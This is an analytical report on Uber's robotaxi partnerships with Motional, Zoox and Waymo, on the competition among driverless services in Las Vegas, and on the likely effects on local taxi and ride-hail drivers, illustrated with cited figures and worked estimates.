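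Uber wants to be the company that turns a working driving system into a business. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi says this also requires customers, dispatch, fleet operations, charging, financing, insurance and dealings with regulators. Uber's AV Labs team is putting hundreds of sensor-equipped cars on the road to collect driving data for all its partners. Khosrowshahi says this is not an attempt to build a rival driving system.

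### What Uber and Motional have disclosed

Uber and Motional signed a ten-year framework agreement in 2022, so it should run until 2032. Motional gave no rides for almost two of those years.

The companies have not disclosed how they divide the fare, who will pay for more cars, whether Motional must supply a minimum number, or on what terms either side can leave. The payment terms matter because they determine who loses money on a quiet day. Suppose that ten cars normally make 200 trips at $15 each, and one day make only 100:

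| Invented payment terms | Motional receives, 200 trips | Motional receives, 100 trips | Uber keeps, 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of fares | $2,400 | $1,200 | $300 |
| $240 per car per day | $2,400 | $2,400 | –$900 |

Motional bears most of the risk of empty cars under the first arrangement, and Uber bears all of it under the second. Without knowing the terms, an outsider cannot tell how much, if anything, Uber would earn from a larger Motional fleet.

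Uber and Motional also haven't disclosed whether their agreement is exclusive. Motional's robotaxis were on Lyft as well as Uber until May 2024, so the 2022 agreement did not stop Motional from working with Uber's main rival at that time. Uber is free to offer other companies' robotaxis in Las Vegas, because it offers Zoox's.

Motional's staff inspect, dispatch and assist the cars, which suggests that Motional pays for this work. Uber may contribute, but neither company has said so.

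### Zoox and the MGM deal

Zoox's cars appeared on Uber on 16 November 2026, about two weeks before the operators left Motional's cars. It was the first time Zoox had offered rides through another company's app, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Uber matches riders with Zoox's cars as it does with Motional's, except that the eligible ride types also include Wait & Save, which is cheaper for riders willing to wait longer.

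Zoox has kept its own app, as Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026) reports, so it can take bookings through either that app or Uber's. It plans to extend the partnership to a second city, Los Angeles, where it would carry employees, family and friends by the end of 2026, then open to paying customers and join Uber in 2027.

Uber and Zoox also signed a multi-year agreement with MGM Resorts, which runs the Bellagio, Mandalay Bay and several other casino hotels on the Strip. The agreement makes them the ride-hailing and robotaxi partners for MGM's Las Vegas properties. The companies will work on pick-up and drop-off points, and on signs to help guests find the cars.

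Signs matter because a guest lost in a casino can hold up a robotaxi for several minutes. If each trip takes 30 minutes, as assumed earlier, cutting three minutes from each pick-up would let a car complete 22 trips in ten hours instead of 20. MGM's cooperation is also valuable because it can decide where vehicles wait on its land. The agreement names Zoox as the robotaxi partner, and it is unclear whether Motional's cars will benefit from the new pick-up points.

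### Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo's arrangement is the most restrictive of the three and the only one with an expected end. Riders in Austin and Atlanta can book a Waymo only through Uber until January 2028, when Waymo plans to start taking bookings through its own app, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

| | Motional | Zoox | Waymo |
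|---|---|---|---|
| Where on Uber | Las Vegas | Las Vegas, then Los Angeles in 2027 | Austin and Atlanta |
| Length of agreement | Ten years from 2022 | Several years | Expected to end in May 2028 |
| Rides through the supplier's own app | No | Yes | From January 2028 in these two cities |

Press accounts give two dates for the end of the Waymo arrangement because Uber's exclusivity is due to end before the contract does. The exclusivity will end in January 2028, when Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026). The contract should expire that May, according to *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (Huang, 2026). Riders will be able to use either app between those dates, and the companies could still agree to continue afterward.

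Waymo and Uber set a precedent for a complete break when they ended their pilot in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars had been on Uber for about three years. Popa (2026) reported the split in June in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*.

Relations between Uber and Waymo had become strained by then. According to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, Waymo objected to Uber's route planning and to how clean the cars were, while Uber objected to limits on how it could deploy them. After a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May, people familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing. Uber had separately written to Waymo about cars that illegally passed school buses.

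Uber evidently does more for Waymo in these cities than it does for Motional, whose own team looks after its cars. This may give Uber a larger share of the income, but it also creates more potential for disputes between Uber and Waymo when a ride goes badly.

Uber and Waymo have also lobbied for rules that would hurt each other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed requiring human drivers to provide at least 85 per cent of the trips on any robotaxi platform during a three-year pilot. Uber could easily meet that rule, but a company with only driverless cars could not. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators, which would be hardest on the smaller developers that Uber wants as suppliers.

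### More than 30 partners and about 700 cars

Uber counts more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, including makers of delivery robots and drones and some companies that have not yet started a commercial service. Uber does not say how many carry riders without a safety operator. At least three do in the United States: Waymo, Zoox and Motional.

The number of cities can be misleading too. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 5 August, Khosrowshahi said robotaxis were live on Uber in seven cities and would be in 15 by the end of the year, but those counts include services with an operator on board. In London, for example, Uber's partner Wayve has permission to run up to 15 electric Ford Mustangs for a year with a safety driver in each. Smart Cities Dive reported from the same call that Uber plans robotaxis in 28 cities worldwide by 2028, but in the transcript Khosrowshahi gives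 that number for cars based on Nvidia's technology, so the total for all suppliers could be higher.

In November, Khosrowshahi said Uber expected to have about 700 fully autonomous cars on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

These targets are far smaller than the numbers Uber gives for later years. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) reported a goal of 100,000 cars with no completion date. By August 2026, Uber was saying that partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network "over the coming years". Two thousand cars would be less than 2 per cent of that. The near-term targets deserve more weight because investors can check them soon and Uber has an incentive to meet them.

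Uber also expects to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over several years. Its August statements do not separate the cost of cars from the cost of charging, but they describe three uses for the money:

- shares in companies that develop driving systems, which Uber usually buys in stages as they reach agreed milestones;
- infrastructure, such as charging, property and fleet operations;
- "offtake" commitments, which are promises to take a certain number of vehicles from a manufacturer.

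Uber would use most of that sum if it had to buy the cars itself. Khosrowshahi expects the robotaxi that Lucid is building for Uber and the software developer Nuro to cost $70,000 to $80,000. At $75,000 each, 120,000 cars would cost $9 billion. Uber is therefore looking for outside investors to finance fleets. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that for every dollar Uber had invested in its software partners, they had raised another $2.50 elsewhere.

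### How a shared app keeps robotaxis busy

Demand for rides varies through the day, and an idle robotaxi still costs its owner money. Uber argues that it can keep a robotaxi fleet busy through the quiet hours and use human drivers for the peaks.

A hypothetical district has 1,200 requests spread over an 18-hour day. A fleet of 30 robotaxis runs all day, and each car can complete two trips an hour, so the fleet can complete at most 60 trips an hour.

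| Time | Requests an hour | Robotaxi trips an hour | Requests left over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to noon | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The robotaxis complete (20 + 60 + 60) × 6 = 840 trips, or 28 per car. In the evening, 360 requests are left over, and on Uber, human drivers take them. If the fleet's owner had its own app and no human drivers, those riders would have to wait or go elsewhere.

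The robotaxis make 840 trips on that first day either way. But if the owner uses its own app, people who cannot get a car in the evening may later stop opening the app in the morning. If the owner lost a quarter of its requests at every hour, each car would make 24 trips a day instead of 28.

The owner could instead buy enough cars for the evening peak. That would take 60 cars, and the additional 30 would serve only the 360 leftover trips, or 12 per car per day. Those 30 cars would cost $2.25 million, at $75,000 each, and sit idle for most of the day.

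The example's assumptions favor both sides. It assumes that the owner's new app gets as many requests as Uber's, which is unlikely, and it leaves out charging time. It also assumes that enough human drivers will show up at 6 p.m. after robotaxis have taken all the morning's work, but that depends on how much drivers can still earn.

Khosrowshahi said on the August call that robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. That is close to the 28 in the example, but it does not show that Uber makes them busier, since he gave no figure for similar cars on their owners' apps. That range would be hard for Motional's cars to reach at present, because a car would have to finish a trip every 24 minutes to make 25 between noon and 10 p.m.

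### When a supplier can do without Uber

The main objection to Uber's plan is that a supplier with a good enough service can attract riders itself and stop sharing fares with Uber. The Next Web's *Uber says it’s building “the world’s largest platform for autonomous vehicles”* calls Waymo Uber's "nightmare scenario" because it could own both the car and the customer relationship.

Waymo also thinks the shared app gives riders a worse service. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking through Uber a "crapshoot" because riders cannot be sure of getting a Waymo. Uber cannot easily remove this uncertainty, because its system keeps a small fleet busy by sending whichever car or driver is available. If every rider could insist on a Waymo, many would have to wait at peak times. A supplier that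 wants loyal customers will therefore judge the app very differently from one that only wants full cars.

Losing a strong supplier could also raise Uber's costs. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) argues that Uber is best off when its partners own the cars. As Waymo enters more cities alone, Uber is more likely to have to finance and own robotaxis itself. It would then bear the losses if they stood idle or soon became outdated.

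Investors share some of this concern. Uber's shares fell by as much as 6 per cent on 5 August, in their worst day in six months, despite strong results. The immediate cause was a slightly disappointing forecast, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors view robotaxis, but the shares were already down 12 per cent for the year.

Uber replies that no single supplier will dominate. Khosrowshahi compares driving systems to large AI models, where many people once expected one winner but several companies now compete. In this view, some robotaxi companies will have their own apps and still use Uber to find extra passengers, much as hotels take bookings directly and through travel sites. Zoox already does this in Las Vegas. The hotel comparison is weaker for Waymo, which is withdrawing from the arrangement after trying it for years.

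Uber's better evidence comes from cities where it competes with Waymo. Uber says its market share in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher in August than a year earlier, even inside the areas that robotaxis serve. But it had also cut prices in several markets, and it lists Los Angeles and San Francisco among those with the largest cuts. Without the cuts, its share in those two cities might have fallen. The Phoenix result is more persuasive because Uber does not list Phoenix among the markets with the largest cuts.

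Krishnamurthy added that the 20 largest American cities provide only 30 per cent of Uber's US bookings and 25 per cent of its US profit. Robotaxi companies have mostly started in large cities, so much of Uber's business will be safe from them for some years, but this delay won't improve Uber's position once robotaxis reach the suburbs.

### Robotaxis in Uber's accounts

Robotaxis are still too few to make much difference to Uber's results. Customers took 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and spent $59.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Uber reported a net profit of $512 million.

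Khosrowshahi said in August that autonomous vehicles were making "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, less than 0.5 per cent of Uber's volume. That figure seems to cover the whole industry, including Waymo's own app. Even the 700 cars that Uber expects by the end of the year would make only 147,000 trips a week if each made 30 a day. Uber's total is about 315 million trips a week, so robotaxis would provide about one in 2,100. With 2,000 cars, they would provide one in 750.

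Uber does not publish robotaxi earnings separately. In November 2025 it said its robotaxi business was unprofitable and would remain so for "a few years", according to the financial news service TheFly. Motional's opening fleet is too small to make that business profitable.

### A second driverless supplier in Las Vegas

The launch helps Uber mainly by giving it bargaining power. Losing Waymo would hurt Uber most if no other company could supply driverless cars, and Uber can now point to two others that do so in public service. Motional is also the supplier least able to leave, because it has no passenger app and no Nevada permit of its own. Zoox has both and had carried nearly a million passengers by mid-November, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026).

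Motional may become less dependent on Uber. It could apply for its own Nevada permit, and an app is much easier to build than a driving system. If it had a few hundred cars in several cities, Motional might decide, as Waymo did, that it could find its own passengers. Its agreement with Uber may prevent this before 2032, but the terms are undisclosed.

Uber protects itself against this by signing up more suppliers, but that can work against its promise to keep their cars busy. If a second company added 30 robotaxis to the district in the example, the 60 cars would share 1,200 trips, and the average would drop from 28 trips a day to 20. There would be enough robotaxis to serve the peak without human drivers.

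Las Vegas is far from that point with Motional's current fleet, though Uber's permit allows up to 1,000 cars. As the fleets grow, Uber's software will more often have to choose between an available Zoox car and an available Motional car. Uber has not said how it will choose. Motional has more to lose from that choice, because Zoox can also find riders for an idle car through its own app.

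## Zoox, Waymo and Tesla in Las Vegas

Motional was the third company to offer the public driverless rides in Las Vegas, after Zoox in September 2025 and Waymo in September 2026. Tesla has permission to run more robotaxis there than all the others combined, but had not opened a service when Motional removed the operators from its cars.

### Zoox started with a few fixed stops

Zoox began with about 50 vehicles in Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Nevada, according to Fortune (2025). Riders could travel only between places that Zoox had approved, such as Resorts World, the Luxor and the entertainment complex AREA15.

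A service with few stops is much easier to prepare. Five stops make only ten pairs, so engineers can drive the routes between them hundreds of times, whereas fifty stops make 1,225 pairs.

Zoox rides were free until 10 August 2026. The company now charges a base fare plus charges for distance and time, but declined to give the rates, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊旗下Zoox将在美国拉斯维加斯启动付费自动驾驶出行服务*. A ride could cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) reported that these were the first US fares for robotaxis without human controls.

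In early September Zoox added trips between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, the first airport it has served, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). By mid-November it had also expanded to Downtown and the nearby Arts District. Riders can book through Zoox's app or Uber.

### When Waymo began carrying the public

Press accounts disagree about whether Waymo already carries the public in Las Vegas, mostly because they describe different stages of the launch:

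- **3 November 2025:** Waymo (2025) announced that it would offer rides in the city from the following summer.
- **8 July 2026:** Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive there without a human specialist, at first only for employees.
- **20 August 2026:** The Nevada Transportation Authority approved Waymo's application to carry paying passengers.
- **14 September 2026:** Waymo began inviting members of the public to ride.
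- **21 October 2026:** Waymo gave its existing Las Vegas riders access to the airport and said it would admit more people gradually "before opening to everyone".

Waymo opened its Las Vegas service to invited riders in September. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) had prematurely announced a launch on 8 July. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) overstated the September opening by saying the cars were available to the general public. A Reuters report carried by KSL the same day, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, correctly described riders as invited. The next day, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) confirmed that Waymo had started carrying them.

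The Nevada record shows that Waymo had the state's approval, and Waymo's October announcement shows that the service was running, because it refers to people who were already riding. TechSpot reports that they have been paying since September. Under the October terms, a tourist who downloads the Waymo app on arrival may still have to wait for an invitation, whereas anyone with the Uber app can be matched with a Motional car.

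Waymo's riders can go anywhere within a 24-square-mile area. In September, according to Herger, the area stretched from Boulder Junction in the south to Sahara Avenue in the north, and from Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east. Downtown was outside the area because it is north of Sahara Avenue. At the airport, Waymo uses zones for autonomous vehicles at Terminals 1 and 3.

### Tesla has a permit but no service

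Tesla has been preparing to operate in Las Vegas for more than a year. It received a state testing permit in September 2025 and has built an operations centre in the area, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). It told shareholders it planned to open there in the first half of 2026 but missed that date.

Tesla's temporary ten-car permit confined the cars to the Strip corridor, barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and prohibited pickups within a quarter of a mile of the airport (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). The Authority approved the larger fleet a day after that article appeared.

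TechSpot found on 3 December that Tesla's website listed Las Vegas only as one of its next destinations, although reports such as *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* (Moon, 2026) could give the impression that Tesla was about to open there. Tesla already gives driverless rides in Model Ys in eight cities in Texas and Florida.

It may not be able to wait much longer in Nevada, because it must open within 120 days of receiving its full permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority.

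### The four services in early December 2026

This table describes the services as of 5 December 2026. Where the latest figure is older, its month is in brackets.

| | Motional | Zoox | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Purpose-built, no steering wheel | Mainly the Ojai | None in service |
| Driverless rides for the public | Since 2 December 2026 | Since September 2025 | Since 14 September 2026 | Not started |
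| Paid | Yes | Since 10 August 2026 | Since September 2026 | – |
| Area | Parts of the Strip, Downtown and shopping districts | Strip, Downtown and Arts District | 24 square miles around the Strip (October) | – |
| Hours | Noon to 10 p.m. | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; 24 hours in other cities | – |
| Airport | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cars permitted | Part of Uber's 1,000 | 100, plus part of Uber's 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
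| Cars in service | Fewer than two dozen | About 50 (August) | A few dozen (September) | None |
| How to book | Uber app | Zoox app or Uber app | Waymo app, by invitation (October) | – |

A company's permitted fleet size is a poor guide to how many cars it operates. Tesla has the highest limit but no cars in service, and Waymo had put only a few dozen of its permitted 1,000 on the road by mid-September.

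The number of cars a company owns can also be misleading. Motional, for example, opened the driverless service with fewer cars than it was already testing in January. Waymo had about 300 Ojais in its commercial fleet around the start of September, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*. It had to divide them between several cities, so it could not have filled its Nevada allowance with Ojais.

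Operating hours also affect a fleet's capacity. Twenty Motional cars working ten hours a day provide 200 car-hours. If Waymo had 36 cars in the city, each working 20 hours a day, they would provide 720 car-hours, more than three times the capacity with less than twice as many cars.

### What a steering wheel is good for

Zoox's vehicle looks more like a small carriage than a car, and passengers sit facing one another. It has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox can use the whole cabin for passengers, whereas Motional's passengers have to leave the driver's seat empty.

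The missing controls make testing harder. Motional could test its car with an operator at the wheel and then remove the operator, but Zoox cannot do this with its robotaxi. Zoox says it tests new software on public roads in converted cars with human drivers before clearing it for the robotaxi. It therefore has to show that results from the test cars apply to the robotaxi, which has a different shape, weight and turning circle.

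The controls also matter when a robotaxi gets stuck. Remote staff at both Zoox and Motional can suggest a route but do not drive. If that fails, Motional can send someone to drive the Ioniq 5 away, while Zoox's staff need another way to move their vehicle. On a narrow casino driveway, this could block traffic for several minutes longer.

Waymo's Ojai falls between the two designs. Quartz (2026) describes it as the first vehicle Waymo designed specifically as a robotaxi. It has a flat floor, a low step, braille markings and doors that open like a lift's. According to AI Directory, it still has a steering wheel, so Waymo has the option of using a human driver.

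Sliding doors need much less room than hinged ones, which can swing into a cyclist or a suitcase in a crowded pick-up lane. Hinged doors are a real disadvantage of adapting an ordinary car, but a small one compared with the time Motional saved by not designing a vehicle from scratch.

Tesla may eventually use both approaches in Las Vegas, with the Model Y, an ordinary production car, and the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel. TechSpot reports that the Cybercab is not yet available to the general public, but Condon's *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* reported in September that Tesla had sent dozens onto the streets of Austin. TechSpot may have meant that private buyers can't get one yet. Neither report mentions Cybercabs operating in Las Vegas.

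### Why robotaxi companies want Las Vegas

Las Vegas receives more than 40 million visitors a year, according to Future Transport News. That is about 110,000 a day, and many arrive without a car. If one in ten visitors took a single ride that a robotaxi could provide, there would be 11,000 rides a day, or 55 times the 200 assumed earlier for Motional's opening fleet. Four companies could grow for some time before they ran out of passengers.

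These visitors also tend to go to the same places. A company that covers the large hotels, the stadium, the convention halls and the airport can serve a good share of their trips without mapping the suburbs. Commuters in an ordinary city travel between thousands of homes and offices, so a service with a dozen stops would be nearly useless to them.

The climate also helps, because Las Vegas gets little of the rain and snow that can obscure lane markings and interfere with sensors. Waymo has warned that severe weather may force it to suspend service in places such as Denver. In Las Vegas, a company can expect to operate nearly every day of the year, although dry weather does not help with the city's dust.

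Operating in Las Vegas probably brings publicity too. Visitors from cities without robotaxis may take their first driverless ride on the Strip and go home willing to take another. IT之家 gives this as one of Tesla's reasons for wanting to operate there.

### Crowds, events and closed roads

The same visitors make the city difficult to drive in. Secret Las Vegas reports that Waymo had to train its system for conditions including heavy pedestrian traffic and complicated multi-lane junctions. The casinos' pick-up lanes are also crowded.

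Events concentrate demand into a short time. If 60,000 people leave Allegiant Stadium after a football game and 1 per cent of them want a robotaxi, those 600 people need 300 trips at two passengers a car. Fifty cars making two trips an hour would take three hours to carry them all in normal traffic, and longer in the traffic after a game.

Waymo has a separate pick-up and drop-off area at the stadium through a partnership it announced in August (Waymo, 2026). Waymo is also the official ride-hailing partner of the Venetian, while Uber and Zoox have their agreement with MGM. Venues control some of the best places to stop, so these deals could determine which robotaxis can stop closest to the entrance.

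Road closures are harder to solve with a contract. The Formula 1 race each November runs along part of the Strip, and crews put up barriers and change lanes for weeks around it, so an accurate map can be out of date within days. Even Waymo, an experienced company, has had trouble with closures and issued a recall over cars that entered closed work zones.

On 8 April 2025, before Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas, one of its robotaxis hit a passenger car there while driving empty. The robotaxi's software had wrongly predicted that the car, which was coming out of a driveway, would keep moving. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles had minor damage. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles, corrected the software and in May issued a recall for the change, covering 270 vehicles.

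It is reassuring that a single minor crash led Zoox to correct the fault across its whole fleet. But Zoox's testing had not caught it, even though cars often hesitate at driveways.

Waymo's safety record is much larger, but it comes from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and does not yet include Las Vegas. Nearly all of its miles come from Waymo's earlier vehicles, because the Ojai took its first public passengers only in late May, about a month before the record ends.

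### How far behind is Motional?

By launch date, Motional is almost 15 months behind Zoox and 11 weeks behind Waymo. The short gap with Waymo understates Waymo's lead, because Waymo had already run driverless services elsewhere for years. Las Vegas was its fifteenth or sixteenth American market, depending on the source, and it began carrying the public there less than ten weeks after announcing employee rides.

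Las Vegas is Motional's first commercial market and its main base for developing the technology, according to *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026). After many years in the city, Motional's staff probably know the casino driveways as well as anyone. But Waymo can apply lessons from other cities, while Motional has no other public driverless service to learn from.

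Zoox is the closer comparison because it is also a young service with a wealthy parent. It still had only about 50 cars in Las Vegas almost a year after the service opened. Motional would match that number if it had 50 cars on Uber by the end of December, as in the earlier example, but it would still need longer hours and permission to serve the airport to offer visitors as much as Zoox does.

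## What the service means for human drivers

Uber sends Motional's cars the same UberX and Comfort requests that it sends human drivers. When a rider accepts a robotaxi, no driver gets that trip. If the rider declines it, the request goes back to the drivers.

Most of Motional's first trips are probably ones that a human driver would otherwise have had. A Motional ride costs the same as any other Uber, so it doesn't attract new riders with a lower price, and people who want a robotaxi can't be sure of getting one. Some tourists may still order a car just to try a robotaxi. Drivers lose nothing when a robotaxi carries someone who would otherwise have stayed put, walked or taken a bus.

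### Drivers and trips in Clark County

The Nevada Taxicab Authority's *Taxicab Industry Statistics* record 12.9 million taxi trips in Clark County in 2025, 4.3 per cent fewer than in 2024, at an average fare of $20.27. In the second quarter of 2026, the authority counted 4,556 active drivers sharing 3,100 cabs. That works out to about 12 trips per cab per day and $1,140 in fares per driver per week, before the taxi company takes its share.

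Drivers who lease their cabs made 55 per cent of taxi trips in the first half of 2026. A leasing driver typically pays the company for the cab and keeps the fares, so the driver bears most of the cost of a quiet day.

The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Revenue and Economic Development* (2023) record 31,414 ride-hailing drivers statewide in February 2023, the latest state count available. That figure may double-count people who drive for both Uber and Lyft. There were 41,869 drivers in January 2019, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported, but fewer than 10,000 active drivers during the pandemic.

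Yearly Uber and Lyft trip totals for Las Vegas are not public, according to The Nevada Independent, although the Nevada Administrative Code requires the companies to report their Nevada trips to the state. Tax records allow a rough estimate:

1. Nevada taxes ride-hail, taxi and limousine fares at 3 per cent. The Nevada Department of Taxation's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives receipts of $45.4 million, which implies fares of $1.51 billion.
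2. Clark County's taxis account for about $0.26 billion, leaving $1.25 billion for everything else in the state.
3. Assume that $1 billion of this came from ride-hailing in Clark County.
4. At an assumed average fare of $20, close to the taxi average, that is 50 million trips.

Including 13 million taxi trips, the county's total is about 63 million trips a year, or 172,000 a day. The earlier examples used a $15 fare for Motional because its trips near the Strip are short, but many ride-hail trips in the county go to the airport or the suburbs.

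### What 10, 1,000 and 7,000 robotaxis could take

The table shows the share of those 172,000 daily trips that robotaxis would take if each robotaxi trip replaced one by a human driver. Ten cars is the size assumed earlier for Motional's opening fleet, 1,000 is the most Uber is permitted, and 7,000 is the combined limit that the Nevada Transportation Authority approved in August for Tesla, Waymo and Uber.

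| Robotaxis | 12 trips per car per day | 20 trips | 30 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| 7,000 | 49% | 81% | 122% |

A Las Vegas cab now makes 12 trips, the earlier assumption for Motional is 20, and 30 is near the top of the range Uber gives for robotaxis on its app.

Ten cars make no noticeable difference to drivers as a group. A thousand cars making 20 trips a day each would do as much work as 1,700 cabs, more than half of those in service. The last figure in the table is impossible without new riders, since 7,000 cars making 30 trips a day each would need more rides than people take in the whole county. Companies would presumably stop adding cars well before that, because the extra ones would sit idle.

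The number of cars matters most and is the hardest to predict, because no company has to use its full allowance. The average fare matters less. An average of $15 instead of $20 would mean more ride-hail trips in the county, and the share taken by 1,000 cars making 20 trips each would fall from 12 to 9 per cent. If the average were $20 but half of the robotaxi trips were new rides, human drivers would lose 6 per cent of trips instead of 12.

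Some drivers would also lose more trips than the county average. If those 1,000 cars worked only in districts that account for half of the county's trips, they would take 23 per cent of the trips there. Someone who drives mainly on the Strip in the afternoon would notice the loss long before someone who takes commuters to work in Henderson.

Drivers can lose work to robotaxis without Uber dismissing anyone, because they wait longer between requests. A driver who used to complete 20 trips in ten hours might complete 18, with the same car payment and insurance bill. If a 12 per cent loss were spread evenly among taxi drivers, each would take in about $130 a week less in fares. Some drivers would then quit, and the rest would win back part of the lost work. Over a year or two, the service might therefore reduce the number of drivers more than the hourly earnings of those who remain.

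Official employment figures would miss most of the service's effect on human drivers. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026) shows 3,900 employees in Nevada's taxi and limousine services in February. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so they do not appear in that figure.

### Evidence from Las Vegas and other cities

Las Vegas went through a similar change after Uber and Lyft began operating there legally in September 2015. The Nevada Independent reports that yearly taxi trips fell from nearly 28 million in 2014 to just over 13 million in 2024. But the total number of rides rose, and on the estimate above, taxis and ride-hailing together now provide about 63 million trips a year. Even if every lost taxi trip went to Uber or Lyft, those 15 million would make up only 30 per cent of ride-hailing's 50 million.

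If robotaxis followed the same pattern, 1,000 of them would take 6,000 trips a day from human drivers, or 3.5 per cent of the drivers' total. The robotaxis' other 14,000 daily trips would be new. This estimate is probably too optimistic. Ride-hailing made it much easier to get a car in places where taxis seldom waited, and the county's population grew over that decade. But Motional's cars serve places where an Uber is already easy to get, at the same price.

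Fare tax receipts rose 13 per cent in fiscal 2024 but only 0.6 per cent in fiscal 2025, which also suggests that the market has stopped growing quickly. In 2023 a state official told senators that taxis, ride-hail cars, shuttles and limousines together were not meeting demand. Robotaxis would have taken less work from drivers if they had arrived during that shortage.

Zoox began offering free robotaxi rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, and taxi trips in the first half of 2026 were still 1 per cent higher than a year earlier, after correcting a misprinted June figure in the state's tables. But if Zoox had 50 cars each making 20 trips a day, it would have provided only 1,000 trips a day, compared with about 36,000 by taxi. Ordinary changes in tourism can easily hide an effect of that size. In February 2025, taxi trips were 18 per cent lower than a year earlier, mostly because Las Vegas had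 hosted the Super Bowl in February 2024.

Cities with more robotaxis should provide better evidence of the effect on drivers, but the figures Uber has given investors don't measure it. Uber has reported a higher market share in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but drivers' trips or pay can fall even when the company is doing well against its competitors.

Austin is closer to Motional's case, because Waymo's cars there also take requests from the Uber app. Uber's trip total in Austin is therefore a poor measure of how its drivers are doing, since it includes Waymo's trips. A useful study would follow the same drivers before and after the robotaxis arrived, and compare those working inside the service area with those working outside it. It would have to record hours as well as trips, because a driver who keeps the same income by working an extra day each week is worse off. The comparison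 would still understate the harm if drivers left the robotaxi area and crowded into neighboring districts.

### What drivers, taxi companies and unions want

Las Vegas drivers were already struggling with costs before Motional removed its operators. Hoodline's *Vegas Rideshare Drivers Pack State Hearing* (2026) reports that dozens of them went to the Nevada Transportation Authority in June to ask for a mandatory fuel surcharge and a minimum rate per mile. They said they filled up about four times a week at $75 a time, and that Uber had recently cut its minimum fare to about $4. A driver who kept the whole fare would need about 75 of those rides to pay for a week's fuel. Officials replied that they could not set fares. The petition *Fair Pay for Las Vegas Rideshare Drivers* makes similar complaints about low base fares and the cost of fuel, repairs and insurance.

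If Nevada set a minimum pay rate for human drivers, Uber would pay more for each of their trips but no more for a robotaxi trip. That would help drivers while robotaxis are scarce, but once Uber had hundreds of them, the rule would give it a reason to send a robotaxi whenever one was free.

Taxi companies warned during the permit proceedings that robotaxis could put thousands of their employees out of work. They have already lost half of their trips to one new competitor. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Semiannual Financial Solvency Report* (2026) projects 13.3 million taxi rides in fiscal 2029, slightly more than in 2025, assuming steady growth of 0.8 per cent a year. The report came out in January, seven months before the August permits, and does not mention robotaxis. If 1,000 robotaxis took 12 per cent of both taxi and ride-hail trips, the 2029 figure for taxis would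 be 11.7 million.

Some taxi drivers now depend on ride-hail apps too. A pilot programme lets passengers get a licensed taxi through such an app, and the Nevada Taxicab Authority (2026) extended it to 31 October. Such programmes bring taxis extra customers, but they also make taxi drivers rely on the same software that decides when to send a robotaxi.

Nevada's unions stayed out of the taxi companies' filings, and their interests in AI are mixed. Reuters' *Nevada unions, politicians caught between AI job creation and destruction* (2026) describes how data centres east of Reno are providing years of work for thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other union members. Ride-hail drivers have no comparable building boom to look forward to. The state's 3 per cent tax has covered rides in autonomous vehicles since 2017, so the state collects it whether or not a person is driving.

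### Uber's reply

Uber says that robotaxis will make the market grow and that the company will still need human drivers, particularly at busy times. The second claim is easy to believe because Motional's hours and service area are limited, and it would be expensive to buy cars that are needed only at peak times.

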